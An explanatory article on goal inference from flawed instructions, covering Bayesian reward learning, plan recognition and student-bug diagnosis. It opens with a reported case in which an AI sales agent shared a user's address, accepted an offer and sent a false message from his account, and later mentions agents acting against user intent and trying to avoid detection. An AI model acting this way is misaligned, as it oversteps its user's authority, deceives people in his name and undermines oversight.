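# Inferring what a user intended from a flawed specification, reward or demonstration

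## What does it mean to recover a goal from flawed instructions?

People tell machines what they want through instructions, permission settings, scoring rules, tests and examples. Any of these can be incomplete or wrong, and a machine that takes them literally will then do something nobody wanted. A machine can instead treat the input as evidence and infer the goal from it, much as a doctor infers the cause of a pain from a patient's description. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and cognitive science study this problem under several names (plan recognition, inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning, reward learning), but their methods overlap.

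A minor incident from September 2026 illustrates most of the problem. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new AI agent, Muse, handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had struck a deal for a keyboard, given the buyer Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer turned up late at night, according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb knew about none of this. An article in Mint put the accepted offer at $600, which is almost certainly wrong, because NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes screenshots posted by Robb that show the keyboard listed at CA$15, and Robb complained of a lowball price.

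*Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the most precise account of what Robb had agreed to. During setup, he could allow Muse to send automatic messages to interested buyers either once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included a pickup address he had typed in himself. He assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said that its review found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

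The intended goal is what a person wants achieved, which may differ from what their words or settings literally say. Robb presumably wanted to sell a keyboard at a price he had approved, to a buyer he was expecting, though the only evidence is what he said afterwards, and hindsight may have made his goal seem clearer than it was. The specification is any explicit statement of what a system should do, in this case the listing, the template and the permission. Muse's actions are distinct from both. Sending the address was within the specification but outside the goal. Accepting the offer is harder to classify, and Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the problem to the gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. The message claiming that Robb was at home served no plausible version of his goal.

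### The evidence and how it goes wrong

Specifications, reward functions and demonstrations are three kinds of evidence about a goal. A reward function assigns a number to each state or course of action, and a system then tries to make that number large. The reward function a designer wrote is the proxy reward, and the one that would correctly express the intended goal, if one exists, is the true reward. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. Each kind of evidence can leave something out, contain a mistake, or be used outside the setting its author had in mind. The table shows each of these flaws in each kind of evidence, using an invented household robot whose owner wants the dining table cleared after dinner.

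| Evidence | Something is missing | Something is mistaken | The setting has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: "clear the table" | The owner does not mention the glass that a guest is still drinking from | The owner names the wrong cupboard for the plates | The owner says the same words when a half-finished jigsaw lies on the table |
| Reward function: a point for each item removed | Breaking a plate costs nothing | The rule pays for each lift, so lifting one plate repeatedly pays best | The same rule scores a robot in a workshop where the tools should stay out |
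| Demonstration: the owner clears the table once | There were no sharp knives that evening | The owner drops a fork in the bin by accident | The robot has one gripper and copies a routine for two hands |

Reward functions are the least familiar of these to most people and probably the easiest to get wrong. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) warns that a simple reward function that roughly captures the intended behaviour will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the people who wrote it. One reason is that designers use rewards both to define the task and to provide what *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) calls "bread crumbs", which help a system learn the task faster. A system that takes the reward literally cannot distinguish a bread crumb from something the designer wanted for its own sake. Inverse reward design addresses this kind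 of mismatch by treating the written reward as evidence about the true one.

Demonstrations mislead less obviously. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes reward functions inferred from two expert players of a game. If a player always goes for nearby targets first, the method will infer a high reward for nearby targets and a low reward for distant ones, even though every target in the game was worth one point. It interprets a habit, or a sensible way of saving time, as something the player values. The paper acknowledges this and treats the inferred rewards simply as information about behaviour.

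A reward can also look right in the environment where a system learned it, yet depend on details particular to that environment. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (*Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, 2020) examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of an input affects the output, and found that the rewards often relied on such details. Learning a reward from people therefore does not remove the problem in the table's last column, where the setting has changed.

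### From evidence to goals

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the keyboard being on sale and a buyer having offered CA$10. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as accept, decline or ask Robb. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Goal inference starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

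Researchers often simplify the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. In the keyboard sale, the features might be the money received and the number of strangers who learn the address. The system can add up each feature along a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, usually discounting later steps a little. It then has to infer the weights, which determine how much money would make up for one more stranger learning this person's address.

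Evidence bears on such unknowns through Bayes' rule. Start with a probability for each candidate goal before the evidence comes in, the prior. Multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if that goal were the real one. Then divide by the total over all the candidates, so that the results add up to one. The result is the posterior. In symbols, for a goal g and evidence e:

P(g | e) = P(e | g) × P(g) / Σ P(e | g′) × P(g′)

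The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate goal g′. Most of the difficulty is in estimating P(e | g), the probability that a person with goal g would have said or done e. Estimating it requires a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goal, beliefs, abilities and errors produce what they say or do.

### Every input as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single human model that covers demonstrations, comparisons, shoves and the off switch. In this model, each of these is a choice from a set of options, though the person often doesn't think of it as one, and the person tends to choose options that score well under the reward they have in mind.

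The scheme needs three ingredients, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) sets out compactly. There is a choice set C, the options that were open to the person. There is a grounding ψ, which translates each option into the trajectory it stands for. And there is a number β (beta), zero or greater, for how reliably the person picks the better option. The probability of a choice c, given a reward function r, is then

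P(c | r, β) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

with the sum running over every option c′ in C. This human model goes by the name of noisy rationality: better options are more likely, but nothing is certain. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all of the probability.

In a comparison, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better, so the choice set contains just those two trajectories, and each stands for itself. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all the available actions at every step, and the score of an action includes what it leads to later. With an off switch, the person can press it, which stands for a trajectory in which the robot halts, or leave it alone, which stands for one in which the robot carries on. A person who presses the switch gives evidence that halting is worth more than whatever the robot was about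 to do.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a system learned most of the tasks tested from comparisons alone, using between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert. The original reward function was hidden from the system. Training language models on human feedback uses much the same calculation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the aim as finding a reward function that makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. This search keeps only the best fit, though several reward functions may fit equally well. Bayes' rule would instead give every candidate a probability.

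### Left or right

A toy example shows how much β matters. A person chooses between left and right. Under goal 1, left is worth 2 and right is worth 0; goal 2 swaps the values. The system initially gives each goal a probability of one half. The person picks left.

Suppose β is 1. Under goal 1, the probability of picking left is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Under goal 2, it is 0.12. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior for goal 1 is 0.88. If β is 0.1 instead, the probability of picking left under goal 1 is exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + exp(0)), which is 1.22 / 2.22, and the posterior for goal 1 is only 0.55. The person made the same choice in both cases, but the system is less confident about their goal in the second because it assumes they are less competent.

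Repeated choices can make up for a person's unreliability. Each independent choice of left multiplies the odds in favour of goal 1 by exp(2β), so ten choices by the unreliable person provide exactly as much evidence as one by the reliable person. The prior matters too. If the system had started with a probability of only 0.1 for goal 1, a single choice of left at β = 1 would raise it to 0.45, and goal 2 would still be more likely.

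In the example, values of 102 and 100 would produce the same choice probabilities as 2 and 0, because the formula uses only the difference between the options. More generally, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that no unique reward function best fits the observed preferences unless the reward for some reference action is already known.

None of this gives the system a value for β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several earlier results in which a better model of the person, including their uncertainty and suboptimal habits, led to better inferences about the reward. It also notes that those works assume the person's policy stays fixed. People get better at things while a system watches them, so using a single β for the whole record is a simplification.

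### What were the options?

The choice set and the grounding can cause as much error as competence, which gets most of the attention. A choice is evidence only relative to what else the person could have chosen. Consider two goals that Robb might have had when he tapped "Allow Always": that Muse should close deals without him, or that it should answer messages and bring offers to him. According to SMARTmania, the alternative was one-time consent. The tap was therefore weak evidence of which goal he had, because somebody with either goal would probably have tapped "always" to avoid a prompt for every message. With invented probabilities of 0.9 for that tap under the first goal and 0.8 under the second, and equal priors, the tap raises the probability of the first goal from 0.50 to just 0.53. If there were a third button, "send messages but ask me before accepting an offer", people with the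 second goal would mostly press that instead. If only one in ten of them still chose "always", the same tap would raise the probability of the first goal to 0.90.

The grounding was also wrong. According to his account in the Los Angeles Times, Robb initially thought that Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting offers, whatever he had pressed. The software mapped the button to a different trajectory from the one he had in mind. Changing β can't fix this mismatch, because he may have chosen well among the options as he understood them. It is unknown whether Muse performs any inference of this kind, and NDTV Profit notes that the screenshots don't show why it acted as it did.

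Outside toy examples, the choice set is often a guess. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the common scheme, applied naively to demonstrations, requires a large and possibly infinite set of everything the person might have done instead. Inaction is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models copying a chatbot's reply as requiring both that the user liked it and that they bothered to act. Suppose a user likes half of all replies and copies one in ten of those. There is still a 47% chance that the user liked a reply they didn't copy, so a system that treats every uncopied reply as disliked would be wrong about nearly half of them.

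### Telling and acting

A system could correctly infer what a user wants and still not act on it. Robb had set a minimum price for another item, and Muse, according to the Los Angeles Times, seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error without explaining it. Mint mentions a fault in the price display, which may be the same error. The minimum was an explicit number, so the error probably didn't come from a lack of evidence about what Robb wanted.

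Any such failure raises two questions, whether the system can tell what the person meant and whether it acts on that understanding. Asking the system separately to state the user's goal tests the first, at least roughly. If it states the wrong goal, a better prompt or a clarifying question may fix the problem. If it states the right goal but acts against it, as language models have done, more evidence about the goal will not help, because the fault lies in what training has led the system to pursue or in controls that failed to block the action. Even an agent with a poor grasp of Robb's wishes would have caused no trouble if it had asked him before every deal. Robb adopted a similar rule, telling Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, but he later disconnected it from most of his apps.

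Incident counts rarely separate the two questions. Mint reports that by May 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a database of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, though Mint's $600 figure is a reason for some caution. Some of the incidents involved attempts to avoid detection, which are hard to explain as a misreading of what the user wanted.

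## How can a system work out a goal from the steps a person takes?

Plan recognition means inferring a person's goal, and the plan they are following, from some of their actions. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and looks for steps that would achieve it. In Bayes' rule, the observed steps are the evidence e, and the hard part is again P(e | g), the probability that a person with goal g would have taken them. Several early methods did not use probabilities.

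Some of that early work concerned conversation. A traveller who asks a station clerk when the Montreal train leaves probably means to catch it, which requires knowing the platform as well as the time, so a helpful clerk gives both. James Allen and Raymond Perrault studied answers of this kind around 1980. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how such dialogue systems recognised a speaker's plan from a single utterance and offered more than the speaker had literally requested.

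However, reasoning backwards from an action to a plan quickly produces too many candidates. Someone who asks for a train's departure time may want to catch the train, meet a friend off it or plan next week's trip, and each of those could belong to a larger plan. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, objected that such reversed rules generate "staggering numbers of possible plans", and that the theory behind them gave no guidance on when to stop applying them.

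### Matching steps to a library

Kautz's solution, first published with Allen in 1986, was to fix the possible plans in advance. A plan library lists the goals a person might have and the steps each involves. His example has four goals. Hiking involves going to the woods, and hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to the bank.

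Suppose an observer sees someone get a gun. The library records that hunters and bank robbers get guns, but it doesn't rule out other people getting them, so the observer can't strictly deduce anything about the person's goal. Kautz therefore adds an explicit assumption that the library is complete, so that every observed step must belong to some goal in it. The observer can now conclude that the person is either going hunting or robbing a bank, but can't tell which.

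Then the same person goes to the bank. The two steps could both be part of a robbery, or the person could be going hunting and separately cashing a cheque. Kautz prefers the smallest number of separate goals that explains every observed step, which here is one, the robbery. If the observer learns from elsewhere that there is no robbery, the smallest explanation has two goals, hunting and cashing a cheque.

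Counting goals is sometimes a poor substitute for estimating probability. In a hypothetical country town, one resident in 50 goes hunting on a given day, one in 20 cashes a cheque and one in a million robs the bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one resident in a thousand does both, so that explanation is a thousand times as likely as robbery, even though robbery involves fewer goals. Kautz conceded that a probabilistic approach had a major advantage here. *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) took that approach. Its model uses facts about the world to build a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each event depends on others, and then finds the most probable plans.

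Using probabilities doesn't add any plans to the library, though. Kautz restricted his theory to stereotyped behaviour for which somebody can list every way of achieving a goal beforehand. The library has no matching plan for a person who reaches a familiar goal in a new way. It also has none for a person who makes a mistake, because the theory covers only correct plans. PROUST, a program that diagnosed errors in novices' code, dealt with mistakes by matching known errors as well as known plans. Kautz accepted the limits of his theory because a recogniser that could construct new plans would have had infinitely many to search.

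### Replacing the library with a planner

By 2010, planning programs had become good enough to construct the plans on demand. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a description of each available action's requirements, effects and cost. An ordinary planner can then find a low-cost plan for any goal, including two goals combined, which libraries handle badly. The recogniser still needs a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each.

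For every goal G on the list, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the order in which they occurred, and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs determines how probable the observation is under that goal:

Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

This is noisy rationality with only two options, taking the observed steps or avoiding them. The person is more likely to choose the one that takes less effort.

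Suppose two candidate goals have equal priors and β is 1. For goal A, the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 6 with the observed step and 8 without it. The difference is −2, so the probability of the step is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. For goal B, the costs are 7 with the step and 6 without it, so the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.27. The posterior for goal A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. Goal B has the remaining 0.23 because the person could be taking a slightly wasteful route to it.

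Comparing with the best plan that avoids the observed step, rather than the best plan overall, can separate goals that would otherwise look equally likely. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an agent on a grid that can move only horizontally or vertically. Three goals lie above it, one directly overhead and the others off to the left and right. The agent moves up. This step belongs to a best plan for each goal, so checking only for that cannot separate them. But starting sideways would have added two moves to the route to the overhead goal and none to the routes to the others. With β at 1 and equal priors, the step therefore raises the probability of the overhead goal from 0.33 to 0.47 and lowers that of the other two to 0.27 each.

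Their previous method, from 2009, was stricter and eliminated any goal for which the observed steps were not part of a best plan. A second grid example shows why they abandoned it. An agent wanders towards one of six goals and reaches goal E, but its path is not a shortest route to any of them, so the old method would have rejected all six. The new method ranks them. After six steps, if the goal is A, the shortest route that includes the path so far is about 3.2 longer than the shortest route that doesn't. If the goal is C, the difference is about 0.8. At β = 1, that makes the path roughly seven and a half times as probable under C as under A. By step 11, only E remains likely.

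Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including spelling words with blocks, delivering packages and attacking computer servers. For each problem, they chose a hidden goal, generated a plan for it and revealed between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, and at least half of the actions visible, the hidden goal always ranked first or tied for first. In the hardest case, the word puzzle with a tenth of the actions visible, an average of 6 of the 20 words tied for first place. Those problems took the planner about 20 minutes each. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds but never ranked the hidden word first.

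These are good results for a method without a library, but the agents' goals were easy to infer. In four of the six domains the hidden plans were optimal, and the two domains with wasteful plans had only two or three candidate goals. The formula is also approximate, because it compares only the best plan that includes the observed step with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans tied for best and only one includes the step, the formula gives the step a probability of one half, when one quarter would be more accurate.

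The recogniser handles irreversible mistakes worst. If the observed step makes a goal unreachable, no plan for that goal includes the step, so the cost difference is infinite and the goal's probability falls to zero. The recogniser therefore rules out a person's real goal as soon as they make it unreachable, which is often when they most need help.

### How people judge one another's goals

People don't usually make this error. Someone who watches a neighbour lock themselves out doesn't conclude that the neighbour wanted to stay outside. Cognitive scientists have tried to model such judgements with inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out in 2009. In this model, an observer assumes that other people plan more or less rationally and reasons back from their actions to their goals. The calculation resembles the one above, but it is meant to reproduce human judgements, including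 mistaken ones, so the test is whether its probabilities rise and fall with people's ratings.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that such models' predictions closely match human inferences. Ramírez and Geffner object on practical grounds that the 2009 version needs the value of every action in every state for every goal, and a complete record of the person's steps.

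Noisy rationality can also misplace a person's error, because it assumes that they have a fair idea of what each action is worth and sometimes slip when choosing. This describes a mistyped word quite well, but it fits less well when somebody leaves for the airport without a passport, since every step they take is sensible given a plan they haven't thought through.

### Plans that fail

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled people's mistakes as errors in their planning rather than in their actions. In their 2020 model, a person considers a limited number of situations while searching for a plan, acts on the most promising partial plan found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one round of planning to the next. At the settings that produced the flawed behaviour in their main tests, it averages 38, in puzzles with around 100,000 possible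 situations. The search is also slightly random, so the person sometimes pursues a less promising plan.

The recogniser runs this model forwards under many hypotheses at once, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When a new action arrives, the recogniser extends any plan that has run out, then gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the action. It never has to solve the whole puzzle for every goal, because it assumes the person hasn't done so either.

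One of the test puzzles, a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems, allows irreversible mistakes. A player wants one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens one door once. In one trajectory, the player wants the blue gem and needs to collect two keys from the bottom of the maze, but it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and gets stuck. The recogniser's inference is uncertain when the player picks up the first key. It rules out the red gem when the player walks past the door leading to it, and settles on blue when the player opens the wrong door. The cost-difference formula would give that last step a probability of zero under the true goal. But a planner who looks only a few steps ahead would naturally open that door, so the mistake is good evidence of the goal.

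In a pilot study, eight people watched ten trajectories in this maze, six of them wasteful or failed, and judged the player's goal every six steps. The recogniser's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a baseline modelled on early inverse planning, which places the noise in the actions. The gap was smaller (0.99 against 0.80) on one trajectory in which the player turned back for a second key. The baseline still rated the yellow gem as most likely after the player had turned round, because it treats backtracking as ordinary noise. The study was small and used only one type of puzzle, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues picked the trajectories to display this kind of failure.

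The recogniser and the baseline were closer in accuracy than in agreement with people. A quarter of the way through a trajectory in the maze, the recogniser ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 44% for the baseline. Three quarters of the way through, the baseline was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%. But this baseline had access to the trajectories in advance, which no real system could have. Without that access it stayed at 33%, which is chance for three goals.

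The flawed trajectories in these tests came from the same planning model that the recogniser uses, which favours it. A better test used 30 trajectories from each of five people, whose way of planning was unknown. Three quarters of the way through each trajectory, the recogniser ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a word puzzle with five possible words. When simulated players gave up planning much sooner than in the recogniser's model, accuracy in the maze fell to 53%, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the fall to behaviour so erratic that inferring a goal from it would be hard with any method.

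### Adding an ambiguous instruction

People who want help generally speak as well as act, and their requests are often incomplete. In a household simulator, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the plates suggest three of each. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS that combines evidence from a person's words and actions.

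CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, with a part for themselves and a part for the assistant. It works out such a plan for each candidate goal. The person then carries out their part and occasionally speaks, mentioning only a few important actions from the plan. A language model estimates how probable the person's exact words would be if they had meant to mention those actions. CLIPS multiplies this probability by that of the person's actions, updates its posterior over goals, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost given the remaining uncertainty.

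The assistant has to leave its own behaviour out of the evidence. In a joint plan the assistant does something useful, so if CLIPS counted its own inaction so far as evidence, it would conclude that the person's goal requires no help. It therefore updates only on the person's actions and words, and treats its own actions as interventions from outside the person's plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for a two-player version of the maze with four gems and 25 for the household simulator. The household problems had 6 to 12 candidate goals, such as setting a table. In the United States, 100 people each judged 15 of the maze problems. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal and, for the maze, the precision of the help, which is the share of chosen actions that were correct.

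| Source of the judgement | True goal, maze | Precision of help, maze | True goal, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | not tested |
| CLIPS, using actions and words | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Literal reading of the instruction | no goal inferred | 0.65 | no goal inferred |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 0.29 | 0.39 | not tested |

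Some of the problems leave several goals equally plausible, so no method could have scored 1 for the true goal. In both settings, words were more useful than actions for inferring the goal, and using both worked better than using either alone. The advantage of words is probably partly due to the design, since a short sequence of moves often fits several gems. In one maze problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, whereas taking the request literally would yield only one.

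Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how much longer plans become when the assistant misreads the person. In the maze, plans based on a literal reading were about 1.5 times as long as those of CLIPS, and plans based on actions alone were 1.68 times as long. The person in these tests was simulated and behaved much as CLIPS assumes, following a joint plan unless the assistant was plainly not doing its part. CLIPS also cannot ask which key the person meant, which might have been quicker than inferring it.

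### Language models as recognisers

GPT-4V scored 0.29 in the maze, the lowest of all the methods and barely above the 0.25 it would have scored by spreading its guesses evenly over four gems. The comparison was not quite fair, because the model saw only the last frame of an animation that people watched in full, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it no worked examples. They suggest that it may have struggled with the spatial reasoning and multi-step planning. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the result supports no conclusion about the models people use now.

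In the same experiment, CLIPS used language models more successfully. Its models were older and weaker, including one with 6.7 billion parameters, but they had a much narrower job. They estimated only how likely a person was to phrase a given command in a given way, and did not have to name a goal. A planner worked out which actions made sense for each goal, and CLIPS combined the results using Bayes' rule. A user can inspect each part of such a system separately, and a mistake in spatial reasoning would come from the planner, not the language model.

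This method works only if somebody can list the possible goals. CLIPS goes through every goal, plan and command it considers possible. That is manageable with four gems, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes unmanageable as the numbers grow. Matt Robb could have wanted many different things from an agent selling his keyboard, and nobody listed them beforehand. Ram and colleagues, who reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems, regard this as the main difference between older recognisers and current systems. The older ones matched behaviour against a library, a demonstration or a fixed model of actions. People now ask for outcomes that fit no predefined plan, so the system often has nothing to match them against.

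Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using a language model to suggest which commands the person might have meant, so that the Bayesian calculation doesn't have to consider every possible command. But somebody would still have to supply the list of possible goals. If the person's actual goal is missing from that list, the calculation gives it a probability of zero, and nothing the person does afterwards can raise it.

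## How can knowledge of common mistakes reveal what someone was trying to do?

Some mistakes, such as using a key on the wrong door, come from planning only a few steps ahead. Others come from a specific false belief. For example, a beginner may think that adding one to a variable makes the computer fetch the next number. Their program will look bizarre until somebody guesses that belief. Systems that diagnose students' errors often use a bug library, a catalogue of known mistakes that helps explain how a sensible intention led to faulty work.

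Johnson and Soloway (1983), in *PROUST*, analyse that beginner's program. PROUST, their diagnostic system, works on programs in the language Pascal. The student's assignment is to read numbers until 99999 appears and report their average, leaving out the 99999. The student's program reads one number into a variable called New, then repeats these lines until New reaches 99999:

```
Sum := Sum + New
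Count := Count + 1
New := New + 1
```

The last line should have taken the next number from the user. If a user types 5, 7, 9 and 99999, the program reads only the 5, averages every whole number from 5 to 99,998 and outputs 50,001.5 instead of 7. Johnson and Soloway think the student overgeneralised. Adding one to Count produces the next whole number, so the student expected adding one to New to produce the next input.

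The same program would be correct if the assignment had been to average all the whole numbers from a given start up to 99,998. For this reason, Johnson and Soloway treat a bug as a property of the relation between a program and an intention, not of the program alone. Diagnosis is therefore somewhat circular, because an observer has to infer the intention and the error together. For example, the line "New := New + 1" is almost certainly a counter in a correct program, but in one that may be faulty it could also be a failed attempt to read input. Only the rest of the code can show which is more likely.

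Whether something is a bug may even depend on the teacher's intention. *A Survey of Automated Consulting in Interactive Programming Environments* (Wolz, 1987) describes a LISP tutor that flags a student's code when it checks for zero with the general equality test. The code works, but it counts as a mistake only because the lesson is about a special function for testing zero.

### Wrong answers from wrong procedures

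Arithmetic is an easier case because a child doing an addition problem presumably means to add, so the main unknown is the procedure. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his errors were random. On one word problem, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, but he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic.

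Whenever a column came to ten or more, the boy wrote the digit he should have carried and forgot the units digit. Working from the right, he added 5 and 8 to get 13 and wrote 1. He then added 7 and 2 and wrote 9, added 9 and 8 to get 17 and wrote 1, and added 2 and 1 and wrote 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication. Brown and colleagues found that students are remarkably good at following procedures, but that the procedures are often wrong.

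BUGGY (Brown and Burton, 1978) uses knowledge of common mistakes to explain wrong subtraction answers. According to Wolz, its catalogue grew to 110 basic bugs and 20 combinations of them. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attribute a bug to a student only if it predicts, over a whole test, which problems the student will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers.

Wolz gives two invented answers based on bugs in the catalogue: 600 − 53 = 653 and 413 − 137 = 336. A student who copies the bottom digit whenever the top digit is zero would give both answers. In the second problem, the student correctly borrows from the 1 in 413, which leaves a zero, and then writes 3 for 0 − 3. A student with the same bug would answer 245 to 307 − 142, where the right answer is 165, so a teacher could set that problem as a check. An interactive successor to BUGGY similarly chose each new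 problem to test its current explanation.

A child with no faulty procedure may still write the wrong digit when tired, and two bugs occasionally cancel out and produce a right answer. Requiring consistent errors helps avoid mistaking a slip for a bug, but it probably also leaves many children undiagnosed. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

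A catalogue also doesn't explain why children make these mistakes and not others. In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn describe their group's own catalogue as ad hoc by design. Their repair theory tries to derive the bugs from something simpler. It starts with a procedure that has a piece missing, perhaps because the student never learned that piece. On some problems the student reaches an impasse, a step they believe they can't carry out. The student then improvises a repair and carries on, where a computer program would stop. Rules called critics reject unreasonable repairs, and the remaining repairs are the predicted bugs.

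This could explain why the student copies the bottom digit. Faced with 0 − 3 and not knowing how to borrow in that column, they need something to write and use the only other digit available. The wrong step would then be a sensible attempt to finish the problem.

Repair theory has to generate every bug that children display and none of the absurd ones that experienced diagnosticians say no child would produce, so it can be refuted in two ways. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged that the part of the theory that generates incomplete procedures was not yet adequate, though the part that generates repairs seemed to be.

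Final answers are less informative when there are many correct ways to reach them. Michael Genesereth made this objection to BUGGY's approach and built the MACSYMA Advisor, which also examined the steps. Users of MACSYMA, a large program for solving mathematical problems, typed one command after another, so the record of a session showed most of their reasoning. According to Wolz, the Advisor took the user's goal and commands and worked from both towards a plan that connected them.

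That plan could include a false belief about the tool. Suppose someone trying to solve an equation uses a command that only simplifies it. The choice would make no sense if they understood the command, but it is reasonable if they believe the command solves equations. In that case, the helpful response is to correct the belief as well as name the right command. However, the Advisor was only a feasibility study and had the knowledge to handle just three problems.

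### How PROUST interprets a program

Beginners' programs vary much more than subtraction answers do. Johnson and Soloway (1984), in *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors*, argue that because of this variety, methods that reason back from a program's faulty behaviour to the bug fail. Many different mistakes can make a program run forever, for instance, so seeing it run forever reveals little about what the student got wrong. Their system, PROUST, instead tries to reconstruct how the student got from the assignment to the code.

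Its main test was the rainfall problem, in which Noah needs a program to help him decide when to launch his ark. The program has to read each day's rainfall until he types 99999, rejecting negative numbers. It then reports the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, and the average and highest daily rainfall.

PROUST receives a description of what the student's program should do, but not how. It takes one goal at a time, such as counting the valid days, and tries different ways a student might have divided it up. A student could count valid days directly, or count dry days and rainy days separately and add the two. For each goal, PROUST searches a library for programming plans that could achieve it. The plan for a counter, for example, sets a variable to zero before the loop and adds one to it inside. The library includes clumsy plans as well as good ones, because beginners often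 use methods an expert wouldn't think of.

Next, PROUST matches each plan to the code. If a variable called Valid appears to count the valid days, PROUST checks whether the program divides the total rainfall by Valid to calculate the average. Finding that division makes the interpretation more credible.

When the code doesn't match a plan, the student may have done something unusual but correct, so PROUST first tries to transform the code into the expected form. One of its 15 transformation rules recognises a counter that a student has updated separately in both branches of a conditional, when one update would have been enough. If no transformation fully explains the mismatch, PROUST looks for a bug that would. It then checks whether another interpretation would need fewer or less serious bugs, and chooses the one that explains the most code while attributing the mildest misconception to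 the student.

Johnson and Soloway give an example where the result depends on this last comparison. A student's program adds one to Valid on dry days and one to Rainy on rainy days, then divides the total rainfall by Valid. For daily figures of 0, 0, 3 and 5, it reports an average of 4 instead of 2.

Perhaps the student meant Valid to count every day and intended to put the same line in both branches, but left one copy out. That would be a slip, like an editing mistake. Or perhaps the student meant to count dry and rainy days separately and add them, but forgot the addition and used the name Valid for both the dry days and the total. PROUST rates a missing plan of this sort as moderately serious. It rates a variable with two meanings as extremely serious, because that suggests the student can't yet design a program. It therefore diagnoses the missing line.

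Severity is only a rough substitute for probability, as the number of goals was in Kautz's plan recogniser. PROUST partly accounts for which plans and goals tend to occur together, but a serious misconception can still be the best explanation if the plan behind it is common enough.

### The test on 206 programs

Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on rainfall programs by 206 students in an introductory course. They used each student's first version that had no syntax errors, so that there would be plenty of other bugs to find. PROUST produced a full report on 137 programs (67%). It rated its analysis of the rest as too poor and gave no diagnosis, because Johnson and Soloway thought bad advice was worse than none.

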